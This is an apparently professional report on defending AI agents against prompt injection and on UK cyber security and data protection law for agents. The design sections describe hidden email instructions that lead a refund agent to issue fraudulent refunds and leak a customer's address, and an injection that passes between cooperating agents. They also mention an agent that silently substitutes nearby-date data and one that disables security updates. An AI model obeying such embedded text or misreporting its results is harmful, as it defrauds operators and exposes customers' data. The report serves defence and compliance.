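4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value derived from others inherits their labels, so an address taken from a stranger's email remains untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that checks the call and the labels on its contents, then allows or denies it.

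These policies are deterministic controls. If the policy for the email tool allows only trusted recipients, the software will not automatically send a message to the attacker's address, whatever either model outputs, but it can ask the user to approve the message. Such checks are also useful when there is no attacker. In its security advice for businesses, OpenAI says that policy controls must remain effective "when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

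*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox. A sandbox that lets an agent send email also lets it send stolen data in a plausible email, because the connection itself is allowed. CaMeL's policies can depend on where the email's contents came from.

This protection works only if the request is trustworthy. If an employee pastes a hostile email into the request, the privileged model treats the email as an instruction. A refund agent would have the same problem if it treated customers' emails as requests, so the retailer has to supply the trusted request, as a standing instruction to handle each email under the refund policy.

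### One hostile email under three designs

Suppose a customer has bought a £35 kettle and a £900 television, among other things. The customer emails the retailer, falsely claiming that the kettle arrived cracked. The email also contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for the agent to refund the last twenty purchases to a new account and add another customer's address to its reply. Assume that every filter misses the email, the model follows the hidden instructions, and the refund tool has no limits of its own.

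| The fraudster's aim | No design control | Plan-then-execute | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund twenty purchases | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Pay a new account | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Obtain another customer's address | Possible | Possible through the planned order search | Blocked |
| Refund the television instead of the kettle | Possible | Possible | Possible unless a policy limits the amount |
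| Refund an undamaged kettle | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Without a design control, the email stays in the text that the model processes before every tool call. Its hidden instructions can therefore affect each step, and the agent can keep searching for orders and issuing refunds until the software stops it.

Under plan-then-execute, the model fixes its steps in advance: read the email, find one order, issue one refund and send one reply. The hidden text can't trigger the twenty refunds because the plan contains only one. But the model fills in the details after reading the email, so the hidden text can still supply the account number and the amount. It can also make the planned search return another customer's order, and the address on that order then appears in the reply.

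In CaMeL, the privileged model might write this program without seeing the email:

```
email = read_email(message_id)
claim = quarantined_model("Find the order number and any damage", email)
order = find_order(claim.order_number)
if claim.item_damaged:
    refund(order, amount=order.price, card=order.card)
    send_reply(order.customer_email, "We have refunded your order.")
else:
    pass_to_staff(email)
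```

The amount and the card now come from the order record, and the reply is a fixed sentence. The retailer still has to write the refund tool's policy carefully. The order number came from the email, so the order record inherits an untrusted label, and a policy that rejected every untrusted value would block every refund. A workable policy would instead check that the order belongs to the customer who sent the email, that the amount is no more than the customer paid, and that the money goes to the original card. The email tool's policy would let the agent send order details only to the customer who placed the order.

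The fraudster can still get £35 by lying about the kettle in plain English, which might also work on a human clerk. If the retailer asks for a photograph and it shows an intact kettle, hidden text can make the quarantined model report damage anyway. The program then takes its refund branch, which the retailer permits. Hidden text can also make the quarantined model return the television's order number. The £900 refund passes every check because the fraudster did buy the television and the money goes to the original card.

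CaMeL cannot check whether the kettle is broken. The retailer can limit losses from false claims with ordinary business rules, such as staff approval for payments above £100, return of the goods before payment, and a limit on claims per customer.

### What the protection costs

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. This worried Willison, because even experienced security specialists struggle to get access rules right.

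Policies also block some legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on the 97 ordinary tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, with policies on and no attacks. Both systems blocked the same 17 tasks, including 6 of the 16 in the banking suite. Another 22 failed under both systems because the plan did not do what the user wanted. The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might reduce these failures. If a live system passed every blocked task to a person, roughly one task in six would need approval, and people who see that many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

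Separating planning from reading has its own drawback, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured without any policies in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent divides each task among specialised agents, gave every agent its own CaMeL system, and ran the 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases on each model.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL |
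|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 lost 13 percentage points and GPT-4.1 lost 40, so the loss appears to shrink as models get better at planning. But the trend is uneven. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Claude Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, while GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 82.1%.

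It is also hard to tell from the table what a deployer using GPT-5.5 would gain from CaMeL, because none of the attacks worked on that model even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show the model is immune, since the attacks did not adapt to it and people have broken every leading model in larger competitions. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore rests on CaMeL's structure, which limits what even a new attack can do.

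Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that finds an order split across two deliveries can run another search, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already allows for it. Some failures were also hard to notice. In several maintenance tasks, one agent could not find data for the dates requested and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the agent above it carried on as if nothing was wrong.

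### Successors in 2026

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily enforce a rule about the whole job, such as requiring the agent to eventually close or escalate every complaint it opens. CaMeLoT checks such rules before any tool runs. It converts the privileged model's plan, which is a program, into a map of every path the program could take. Software called a model checker then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model is given a description of the problem and tries to write a better plan. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT and a simplified CaMeL on seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, using rules chosen to go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans and the simplified CaMeL caught one. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in advance, and it may reject some safe plans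 because it simplifies loops.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a weakness that appears when several agents work together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Hostile text in the applicant database passed through the first two agents without affecting their plans. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its instructions to a third agent, which treated all of the instructions as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well. A retailer would face the same risk if one agent summarised complaints and sent the summaries to another that paid refunds.

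Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter stops untrusted data from entering the instructions. No attack in their tests succeeded against it. The extra restriction cut GPT-5.5's task completion from 73.2% to 66.0%, and GPT-4.1's from 38.1% to 24.7%. Multi-CaMeL also shares a flaw with CaMeL: the interpreter can miss indirect influence. For example, a program might set the refund method to "voucher" and change it to "card" only if the email mentions a card. If the email doesn't mention one, the interpreter may still label "voucher" as trusted, although the outcome depended on the email.

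Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner has to anticipate every pop-up and page layout without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo's tasks, and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected agents. They also showed that false data can steer an agent down a branch its plan allows. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to a malicious site. Policies help little here, because a click at a given point on the screen could do anything. A retailer with a choice is therefore safer giving its agent a refund tool with named inputs than having it click through the payment system's web pages.

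Tests by other researchers have had mixed results. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks succeeded no more than 6.4% of the time in nine pairings of a model with either CaMeL or a similar defence called DRIFT. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded 35% to 50% of the time. But *INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable benefit from a CaMeL-style check on agents that use the command line. That version fixed its policy before the agent read anything untrusted, but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model, so the result does not extend to the full system. It does suggest that deployers should be wary of products that use CaMeL's name but only some of its parts.

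Refunds suit these designs better than web browsing or coding, since most refund emails call for the same few steps. The retailer's developers could write the program above once and use it for every email, using a model only to extract the order number and the damage claimed. This would remove the planning errors behind most of CaMeL's lost tasks, but staff would have to handle any request the program did not cover.

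## The AI security code, cyber law and rules for public bodies, 2025 to 2026

No UK law requires a retailer to build its refund agent with CaMeL or any other particular design. The government's general advice on AI security is a voluntary code from January 2025. Cyber security law covers only essential services and certain digital services. A bill to extend it was still before Parliament in early December 2026. Public bodies have further rules for their own use of AI.

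### The 2025 code

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) with the NCSC. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal.

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
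| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and other people affected |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Each principle contains numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Even the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow the code, and no regulator can fine a company simply for ignoring it.

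Most of the work falls to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators put it to use, either in their own organisation or for a client under contract. Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. A retailer that buys a finished refund agent is a system operator. If its own staff build the agent around a rented model, it is also a developer. Either way, it is probably the data custodian for the order database.

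In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan for a code and an international standard, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. This support doesn't show that following the code prevents attacks.

### Applying the code to the refund agent

Provision 2.6 requires the retailer to give the agent only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each. The agent needs to search orders, issue refunds to the original card and send replies, but it doesn't need to access the payroll system or change a customer's bank details.

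Under Provision 4.3, an organisation that relies on human oversight to control a risk must build and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. For example, if staff must approve refunds above £100, the payment software should hold the money until someone approves the refund, because a rule in the staff handbook would not be enough.

Provision 9.2 requires the retailer to test the agent before deployment, and the code recommends using independent testers. The code also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The tests should cover the whole product, because a weakness can lie outside the main model, as it did with the older model behind Claude Fable 5.1.

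Provision 6.5 calls for an incident plan and a recovery plan, and the retailer must test both. For the refund agent, the plans might set out who can revoke its keys at a weekend, how staff cancel queued refunds and how they remove a hostile note from the agent's memory. Staff will also need the logs that provision 12.1 requires, because they cannot tell which refunds to reverse without a record of each tool call.

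DSIT wrote the code before agents were common, and the glossary has no entry for them. The code lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software, but it gives more detail on attacks against models and their training data, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in that data.

As a result, some provisions don't fully suit agents. An agent that issues refunds in the morning and updates addresses in the afternoon could hold both sets of permissions all day and still satisfy provision 2.6, because it needs both for its functions. Under least privilege, it would hold each set only while doing the task that requires it. The code recommends that developers make a system's outputs easy for people to assess, but a person supervising an agent has to assess an action and the evidence for it before the agent acts. No provision specifically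 requires a means of stopping an agent quickly or covers agents that pass instructions to one another.

The code also requires organisations to check and sanitise inputs. Its glossary defines sanitising as cleaning data to remove errors and malicious content. A simple rule can do this for an order number, which should contain only digits, but not for a customer's email, which can contain any words.

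### From code to European standard

From the start, the government intended the code to become an international standard. It submitted the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* explained that the text would form the basis of a standard, TS 104 223, and an accompanying guide, TR 104 128. ETSI published the standard in April 2025 as a technical specification, which its own members can approve. In January 2026 it released a successor, EN 304 223. "EN" stands for European Standard, which carries more weight because national standards bodies must approve it.

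EN 304 223 keeps the code's 13 principles and five stages, so the gaps on agents probably remain. DSIT (2025) promised to update the code and its guide to mirror the standard. The standard is also voluntary, but a numbered standard is easier to write into a contract than a government policy document, especially when the supplier is abroad.

### The law in force

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (NIS Regulations) are the UK's main cyber security law for essential services. They cover larger operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. They also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services, except those run by small firms. A retailer that hosts other sellers online may count as a marketplace under these rules, but one that sells only its own goods does not.

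Organisations covered by the regulations must take appropriate and proportionate measures to secure the systems their service depends on. They must report an incident within 72 hours if it significantly affects the service. The maximum fine is £17 million. The regulations contain no special rules for AI, so a water company that relies on an agent to schedule its pumps must secure the agent as it would any other system the water supply depends on.

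Many regulators use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework to judge whether measures are adequate. The framework has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting security events and limiting the effect of incidents. These are divided into 14 principles, which describe results and leave the choice of technology to the organisation. An assessor looking at the water company's agent might check that it has its own account, that someone reviews its access, and that engineers can run the pumps without it. The NCSC expanded the framework's coverage of AI risks in August 2025. The framework is guidance, but a poor result can lead a regulator to enforce the underlying binding duty.

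### Who the new Bill would cover

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to extend these regulations. Shelby's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) called it the most significant reform of UK cyber security legislation in nearly a decade. The bill would add managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT), data centres and "designated critical suppliers", which regulators would choose individually. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* also lists large load controllers, companies that can remotely switch large amounts of electricity use on or off.

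Ordinary shops would remain outside the Bill's scope. The minister told MPs that it was for services that have little or no alternative and whose failure poses an immediate threat to daily life, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*. The minister's examples were "keeping the lights on, the taps running and the NHS going". The minister said that supermarkets and car makers should also protect themselves, but that the government wanted to avoid unnecessary burdens. The Bill would therefore leave out some businesses that have suffered very disruptive attacks. An attack in 2025 stopped Marks & Spencer from taking online orders for more than six weeks, but its customers could shop elsewhere.

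A supplier of agents could come within the Bill in several ways, including by providing a managed service. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced, defines a managed service as the ongoing management of a customer's IT systems by a provider that connects to them. An agent that resets passwords and installs updates for clients fits that definition. A refund agent also connects to a client's systems, but it handles complaints rather than managing those systems, so it probably isn't a managed service.

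The agent's supplier might instead count as a cloud provider if it hosts the agent on shared computers. The position was unclear enough that a member of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to find out whether a "relevant digital service" includes AI agents (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Members often use such amendments to get the government to explain a clause, without expecting to change it.

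Small suppliers are generally exempt, but regulators could still bring one into scope by designating it as critical, as the minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). A critical supplier must deal directly with a regulated organisation, and a failure of its systems must be able to disrupt a service in a way that significantly affects the economy or daily life.

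| Supplier | Likely position under the Bill |
|---|---|
| A company with 200 staff whose agent administers clients' IT systems | Covered as a managed service provider |
| A company of the same size that hosts refund agents for retailers | Uncertain; it may be a cloud provider |
| A company with 15 staff whose agent schedules a water company's pumps | Covered only if a regulator designates it |
| A company that licenses agent software for customers to run themselves | Probably outside, unless a regulator designates it |

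The company that trained the underlying model may sell it to the pump scheduler and have no contract with the water company. It would then not be a direct supplier to the essential service, and a regulator could not designate it on that basis.

Ministers have considered going further. In August, *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported a proposal that could ban essential services from buying from vendors the government considers risky. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Either power could force a deployer to replace the model inside its agent, so essential service operators have some reason to choose an agent that can work with more than one model.

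### When an agent's failure is reportable

A regulated organisation would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC would receive both. Managed service providers, data centres and digital services would then have to identify and tell the customers likely to have been harmed, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explained. The duty would also cover significant incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service.

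This last change matters for agents because an agent may keep working normally after an attacker has taken it over. Suppose a company manages IT for several hospitals and uses an agent to deal with support tickets. On Monday a hostile ticket leads the agent to create an administrator account for an attacker. Every hospital system keeps running, and the company's staff discover the account at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. The incident would very likely be significant, since an outsider has had control of hospital systems. The company would owe its first notification by 3 p.m. on Wednesday and its full report by 3 p.m. on Friday. Under the 2018 regulations it has no duty to report, because they do not cover managed service providers.

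An agent's own mistake could also count as an incident. The Bill's definition covers events capable of having an adverse effect, whether or not anyone intended harm. An amendment listed by UK Parliament would have narrowed this to events likely to have an adverse effect. Under the wider wording, an agent that switches off security updates to avoid a restart has caused an incident even if nobody exploits the gap, but the company would have to report it only if it met the separate test of significance.

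The retailer would rarely have to report the refund agent's failures under the Bill. Twenty fraudulent refunds are a loss to a business that the Bill does not regulate. If the agent leaks customers' addresses, the retailer may have to report the leak under data protection law instead.

TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records a debate among MPs on 5 February about whether incident reports should identify AI as a cause. Proposed amendments would have made organisations describe any machine learning system involved in an incident and consider whether it had failed in a way new to their sector, even if other controls had prevented the harm. The NCSC's incident team would have had to pass technical details to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. Kanishka Narayan, for the government, replied that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give too much priority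 to one source of risk. The opposition spokesman who moved the lead amendment withdrew it.

Narayan's argument has some force, since a hospital that can't access its records needs the same urgent help whatever caused the fault. But the amendments would also have produced evidence about near misses. If a payment limit stops a hijacked agent, the attack may do too little harm for anyone to report it, so other organisations using the same model would learn nothing from it.

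By October the government had partly changed its position. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry were to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read a new clause tabled that month as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI.

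### Penalties and progress

The Bill would set two levels of maximum fine. Kennedys gives these as £10 million or 2% of turnover, and £17 million or 4% of turnover for more serious breaches, whichever is larger in each case. At the higher level, the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above £425 million. A company with a turnover of £1 billion could be fined up to £40 million, compared with £17 million under the present regulations.

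The Bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. It reached the House of Lords in June. In October peers defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and a register of foreign powers that pose a cyber threat (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reported that the Lords would examine the Commons' changes on 7 December.

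Even after the Bill becomes an Act, most of the new duties will depend on secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make under an Act. These will have to set out, for example, which security measures companies must take and when an incident counts as significant. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) noted that the government planned to consult on these regulations first. Compliance Hub (2026), a website for compliance staff, expected the duties to take effect around 2028. Until then, the 2018 regulations continue to apply.

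### Rules for public bodies

Most of the public sector would be outside the Bill, which Martin reported as a common criticism. NHS trusts are an exception because health care is an essential service. A senior official at the Government Cyber Unit told a Lords committee that government and the wider public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". Government policy, not the NIS Regulations, requires central departments to assess their most important systems against the Cyber Assessment Framework, through a scheme called GovAssure.

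The Government Digital Service published the *AI Playbook for the UK Government* in February 2025. Its ten principles for civil servants include using AI lawfully and securely, keeping meaningful human control at the right stages, and involving procurement staff from the start. If a department used an agent to refund overpaid passport fees, officials following the playbook would need to decide which refunds a person must check and plan how to monitor the agent once it was live. The playbook is guidance and contains far less technical detail than the 2025 code. Departments can find advice specific to agents in the guidance that the NCSC and its foreign partners issued in May 2026.

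Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central departments must also publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The passport agent would do both. Its record would describe what the agent does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it, though the department could withhold details that would help an attacker. The duty comes from government policy, and departments were slow to comply. The Commons Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025.

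The NHS has stricter rules where software could harm patients. Two clinical safety standards have a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses it. Both organisations must appoint a clinician to oversee safety, keep a log of hazards and set out the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

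For an agent that books hospital appointments, the log might include the risk that it cancels an urgent cancer referral. A hidden instruction in a patient's message or a misread date could cause that, and the hospital has to control the hazard in both cases. One way is to have ordinary software refuse to cancel an urgent referral unless a member of staff confirms it. The standards are older than language models, but they suit agents fairly well because they start from the harm and work back to its causes.

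### How a voluntary code gains force

The 2025 code can become binding through a contract. Provision 2.7 recommends that organisations check whether their outside suppliers follow the code, which gives each organisation that adopts it a reason to ask its suppliers to do the same. If the refund agent's supplier promises in its contract to meet EN 304 223 and then fails to test the agent, the retailer can claim for breach of contract. This works best for buyers with bargaining power, because a small retailer usually has to accept a large AI company's standard terms, including any that pass liability to the retailer.

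Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, is an example of a voluntary scheme that procurement can spread. The government requires it for some public contracts, and in October 2025 ministers urged the country's largest companies to require it of their suppliers. Osborne Clarke described a government playbook to help companies do this. The certificate covers controls such as firewalls, software updates and user access. A supplier could hold it and still sell an agent that follows hidden instructions in an email, so a buyer of agents would have to ask for more than the certificate.

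Insurers can have a similar effect by asking whether a company tests its agents and limits their permissions, then setting the price or conditions of cover accordingly. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must give a fair account of its risks when it buys a policy. If a retailer wrongly states that it follows the code, the insurer might reduce its payment after a loss or refuse to pay.

In a negligence claim, a court might also treat the code as evidence of the precautions a reasonable organisation would take. Whether a retailer had followed the code would not decide the claim on its own. The code gives little detail on agents, so a retailer that followed it but disregarded the more specific 2026 advice could struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

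## Data protection law and automated decisions, 2025 to 2026

Data protection law applies to the retailer because its refund agent handles personal data, even though the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not apply. The main law is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended. The UK GDPR has no separate rules for AI agents, so the ICO applies the general duties to them. Those duties cover an agent's decisions about people as well as how securely it handles their data.

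### Who answers for the agent

The UK GDPR divides responsibility between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor uses the data on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller for the refund agent because it chose to automate refunds and decided which records the agent could open. A company that hosts the agent for the retailer is normally a processor, and so is the AI company whose model the host uses.

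Article 28 allows the retailer to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees about data protection, and requires a written contract. The contract must limit the host to the retailer's documented instructions and cover security, audits and deletion. The host also needs the retailer's permission before passing customers' emails to the AI company. If either company uses those emails to train a model for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

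The agent has no legal role of its own. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, the ICO accepts that deployers don't fully control how agents behave. But deployers still decide whether to use an agent and how much risk to tolerate, so they remain responsible. If the refund agent sent a customer's address to a parcel-tracking website that the retailer never chose, the retailer would be responsible, and a regulator would probably ask why the agent could connect to that website.

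The ICO took the same view of advertising agents in *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026). It added that organisations need evidence from suppliers about data sources, purposes and controls, and should not rely on labels or contractual promises alone. For the refund agent, that evidence might include test results and a list of every company that receives customers' emails.

### What the agent may know

Purpose limitation means collecting personal data for specified purposes and not reusing it in ways incompatible with them. The retailer holds order histories to deliver goods and deal with complaints, so it can let the agent check them when a customer claims a refund. Using the agent to search those complaints for customers to target with advertising would be a different purpose. The ICO is concerned that organisations will define purposes broadly enough to cover anything an open-ended agent might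 do. "Handling refund claims" is specific enough to limit the agent's use of data, unlike "improving customer service", which could cover almost anything.

Data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires. Some organisations the ICO consulted argued that agents perform better with more context. The ICO says an organisation needs a justifiable reason for each kind of access, and that the chance that data will be useful later is not enough. It compares managing an agent's access to personal data with the security principle of least privilege.

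Least privilege and data minimisation overlap, but least privilege also covers powers that involve no personal data, and minimisation also covers what each record contains. For example, a retailer may let an agent open only the sender's orders, but if every search also returns the customer's date of birth, the retailer is still giving the agent more data than it needs.

An agent's memory can also make it harder to comply with the accuracy principle, which requires organisations to correct wrong data promptly. If the agent confuses two customers with the same name and saves a note that the wrong one has claimed twice this year, it may treat that customer's next claims with suspicion. The ICO expects such errors to be harder to trace as agents draw on more sources and add their own inferences. The retailer can make them easier to correct by storing each note with a link to the order it came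 from.

Stricter rules apply to health information and other "special category" data. A refund agent may receive such data unprompted, for example when a customer explains that a return is late because of a hospital stay. It might also infer diabetes from an order for a glucose monitor. In the designs described earlier, a quarantined model could extract only the order number and the damage claimed, which would keep the hospital stay out of the refund decision. The stricter rules would still apply when that model read the email, because the retailer would be processing health data at that step.

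### Turning the duties into controls

Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. The retailer must build the duties into the agent from the start, and by default the agent must use no more personal data than each purpose needs. A key finding of the ICO's January report is that an agent's design and architecture affect how the law applies. An agent that has access to databases it doesn't need, or that can't be stopped, creates more legal risk than a restricted agent doing the same job.

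| Duty | Control on the refund agent | Main layer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | The agent has no tool for building marketing lists | Agent design |
| Data minimisation | The order search returns only the sender's orders, without dates of birth | Identity and permissions |
| Accuracy | Notes in memory link to their source and expire after a year | Agent design |
| Security | Replies go only to the address on the order; software suspends the agent if it opens records unusually fast | Permissions, sandbox, monitoring and shutdown |
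| Reporting a data breach | Logs record whose details the agent opened and where it sent them | Monitoring |
| Safeguards for automated decisions | A customer can reach an employee who has the power to pay the refund | Human review |

Filters and model safeguards also count towards the security duty, but they are a weak basis for meeting the other duties, which depend mostly on what the agent can access.

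The retailer would record these choices in a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires one before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, evaluate the risks and set out measures to reduce them. The refund agent probably needs one, since it applies new technology to many customers and may refuse them refunds. If a high risk would remain after the planned measures, the retailer must consult the ICO before processing starts. It should revisit the assessment when it adds a tool or changes the model.

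### Security and two recent penalties

Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the harm that could result. It also requires regular testing of those measures. A successful attack does not by itself prove a breach of Article 32. If hidden text in an email made the agent disclose another customer's address, the ICO would look at the precautions the retailer had taken. A retailer that relied on a filter alone would struggle to show that its measures were appropriate, because the NCSC had publicly warned that filters cannot reliably stop prompt injection, and restricting where the agent can send customers' details is fairly cheap.

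In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced Computer Software Group, an IT supplier to the NHS, £3.07 million. The case did not concern AI agents, but it shows how the ICO treats gaps in a company's defences. In 2022 attackers had entered the systems of Advanced's health and care subsidiary through a customer account without multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. They took data about 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people who were receiving care. Advanced used multi-factor authentication on many of its systems, but the attackers needed only one account without it. This was the ICO's first fine against a processor, a company that handles personal data on behalf of others, so a company that hosts agents for clients cannot assume that only the clients will face penalties.

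In October the ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 attack in which hackers stole data about 6.6 million people. An employee had unintentionally downloaded a malicious file, and Capita's systems raised an alert within ten minutes. The company took 58 hours to quarantine the device, against a target of one hour. In that time the attacker gained administrator privileges and moved across the network. Capita had not separated its administrator accounts into tiers, a precaution that limits what an intruder can do with any one account. This weakness had come to the company's attention at least three times.

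Capita's detection worked, but its access controls and response failed. The same failure could do serious harm with an agent, because software can work through records all weekend. If a hijacked refund agent leaked one customer's details every ten seconds, it would expose 360 customers in an hour and 20,880 over a 58-hour weekend. Software can suspend the agent as soon as an alert fires, without waiting for an employee to read it.

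The retailer must also report a personal data breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to customers is high, it must tell them too. These duties apply to accidents as well as attacks, so an agent that misreads an order number and emails one customer's address to another has caused a breach. The retailer will need its logs to work out who to tell.

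### From Article 22 to Articles 22A to 22D

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that were made by software alone and had a legal or similarly significant effect. The text reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22* exempts decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A retailer would have struggled to show that an automated refusal was necessary for a contract if its staff could have made the same decision.

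*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 80* (2025) replaced this with four articles:

- Article 22A defines a significant decision and a solely automated one.
- Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use special category data.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for the people affected.
- Article 22D lets ministers add detail through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve.

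The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO describes it as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. An organisation can now usually rely on its legitimate interests if it can show a genuine need that people's own interests do not outweigh. This makes automation easier for the retailer but leaves it more to the customer to notice a bad decision and object to it.

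Two restrictions matter for an agent that looks for fraud. If a significant automated decision uses special category data, the organisation must meet extra conditions, such as the person's explicit consent. The organisation also cannot base a significant automated decision on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. Preventing crime is on that list, so a retailer could not use it to justify an agent closing suspected fraudsters' accounts. The retailer would instead have to weigh its own interests against the customers'. Breaches of Articles 22B and 22C carry the higher maximum fine under the UK GDPR, which is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger.

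### Refund refusals and account closures

Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the new rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human was meaningfully involved in it.

Under these rules, a decision requires some evaluation of personal information. For example, the ICO does not count it as a decision when software rejects a type of payment card the business has chosen not to accept. A person made that decision when setting the rule, and the software only applied it. Deterministic controls therefore have a legal advantage as well as a technical one. A retailer is probably outside the rules if ordinary software rejects a return because the 30-day period has ended, but an agent that judges a claim dishonest from a photograph and the customer's history is making a decision.

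A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A legal effect is one on a person's legal status or rights. For similarly significant effects, the ICO lists areas to consider, including people's finances, jobs, housing, reputation and access to essential services. It gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example, and says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can qualify but video recommendations are less likely to.

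The ICO's chapter has no example about refunds. The table applies the chapter's tests to the retailer, assuming that nobody reviews the outcome first.

| Outcome | Is it significant? | Do the rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses £35 for a kettle | Probably not for most customers | Probably not |
| Agent refuses £900 for a television because of past claims | Possibly, especially for someone with little money | Possibly |
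| Agent closes an ordinary shopping account | Probably not, if the customer can shop elsewhere | Probably not |
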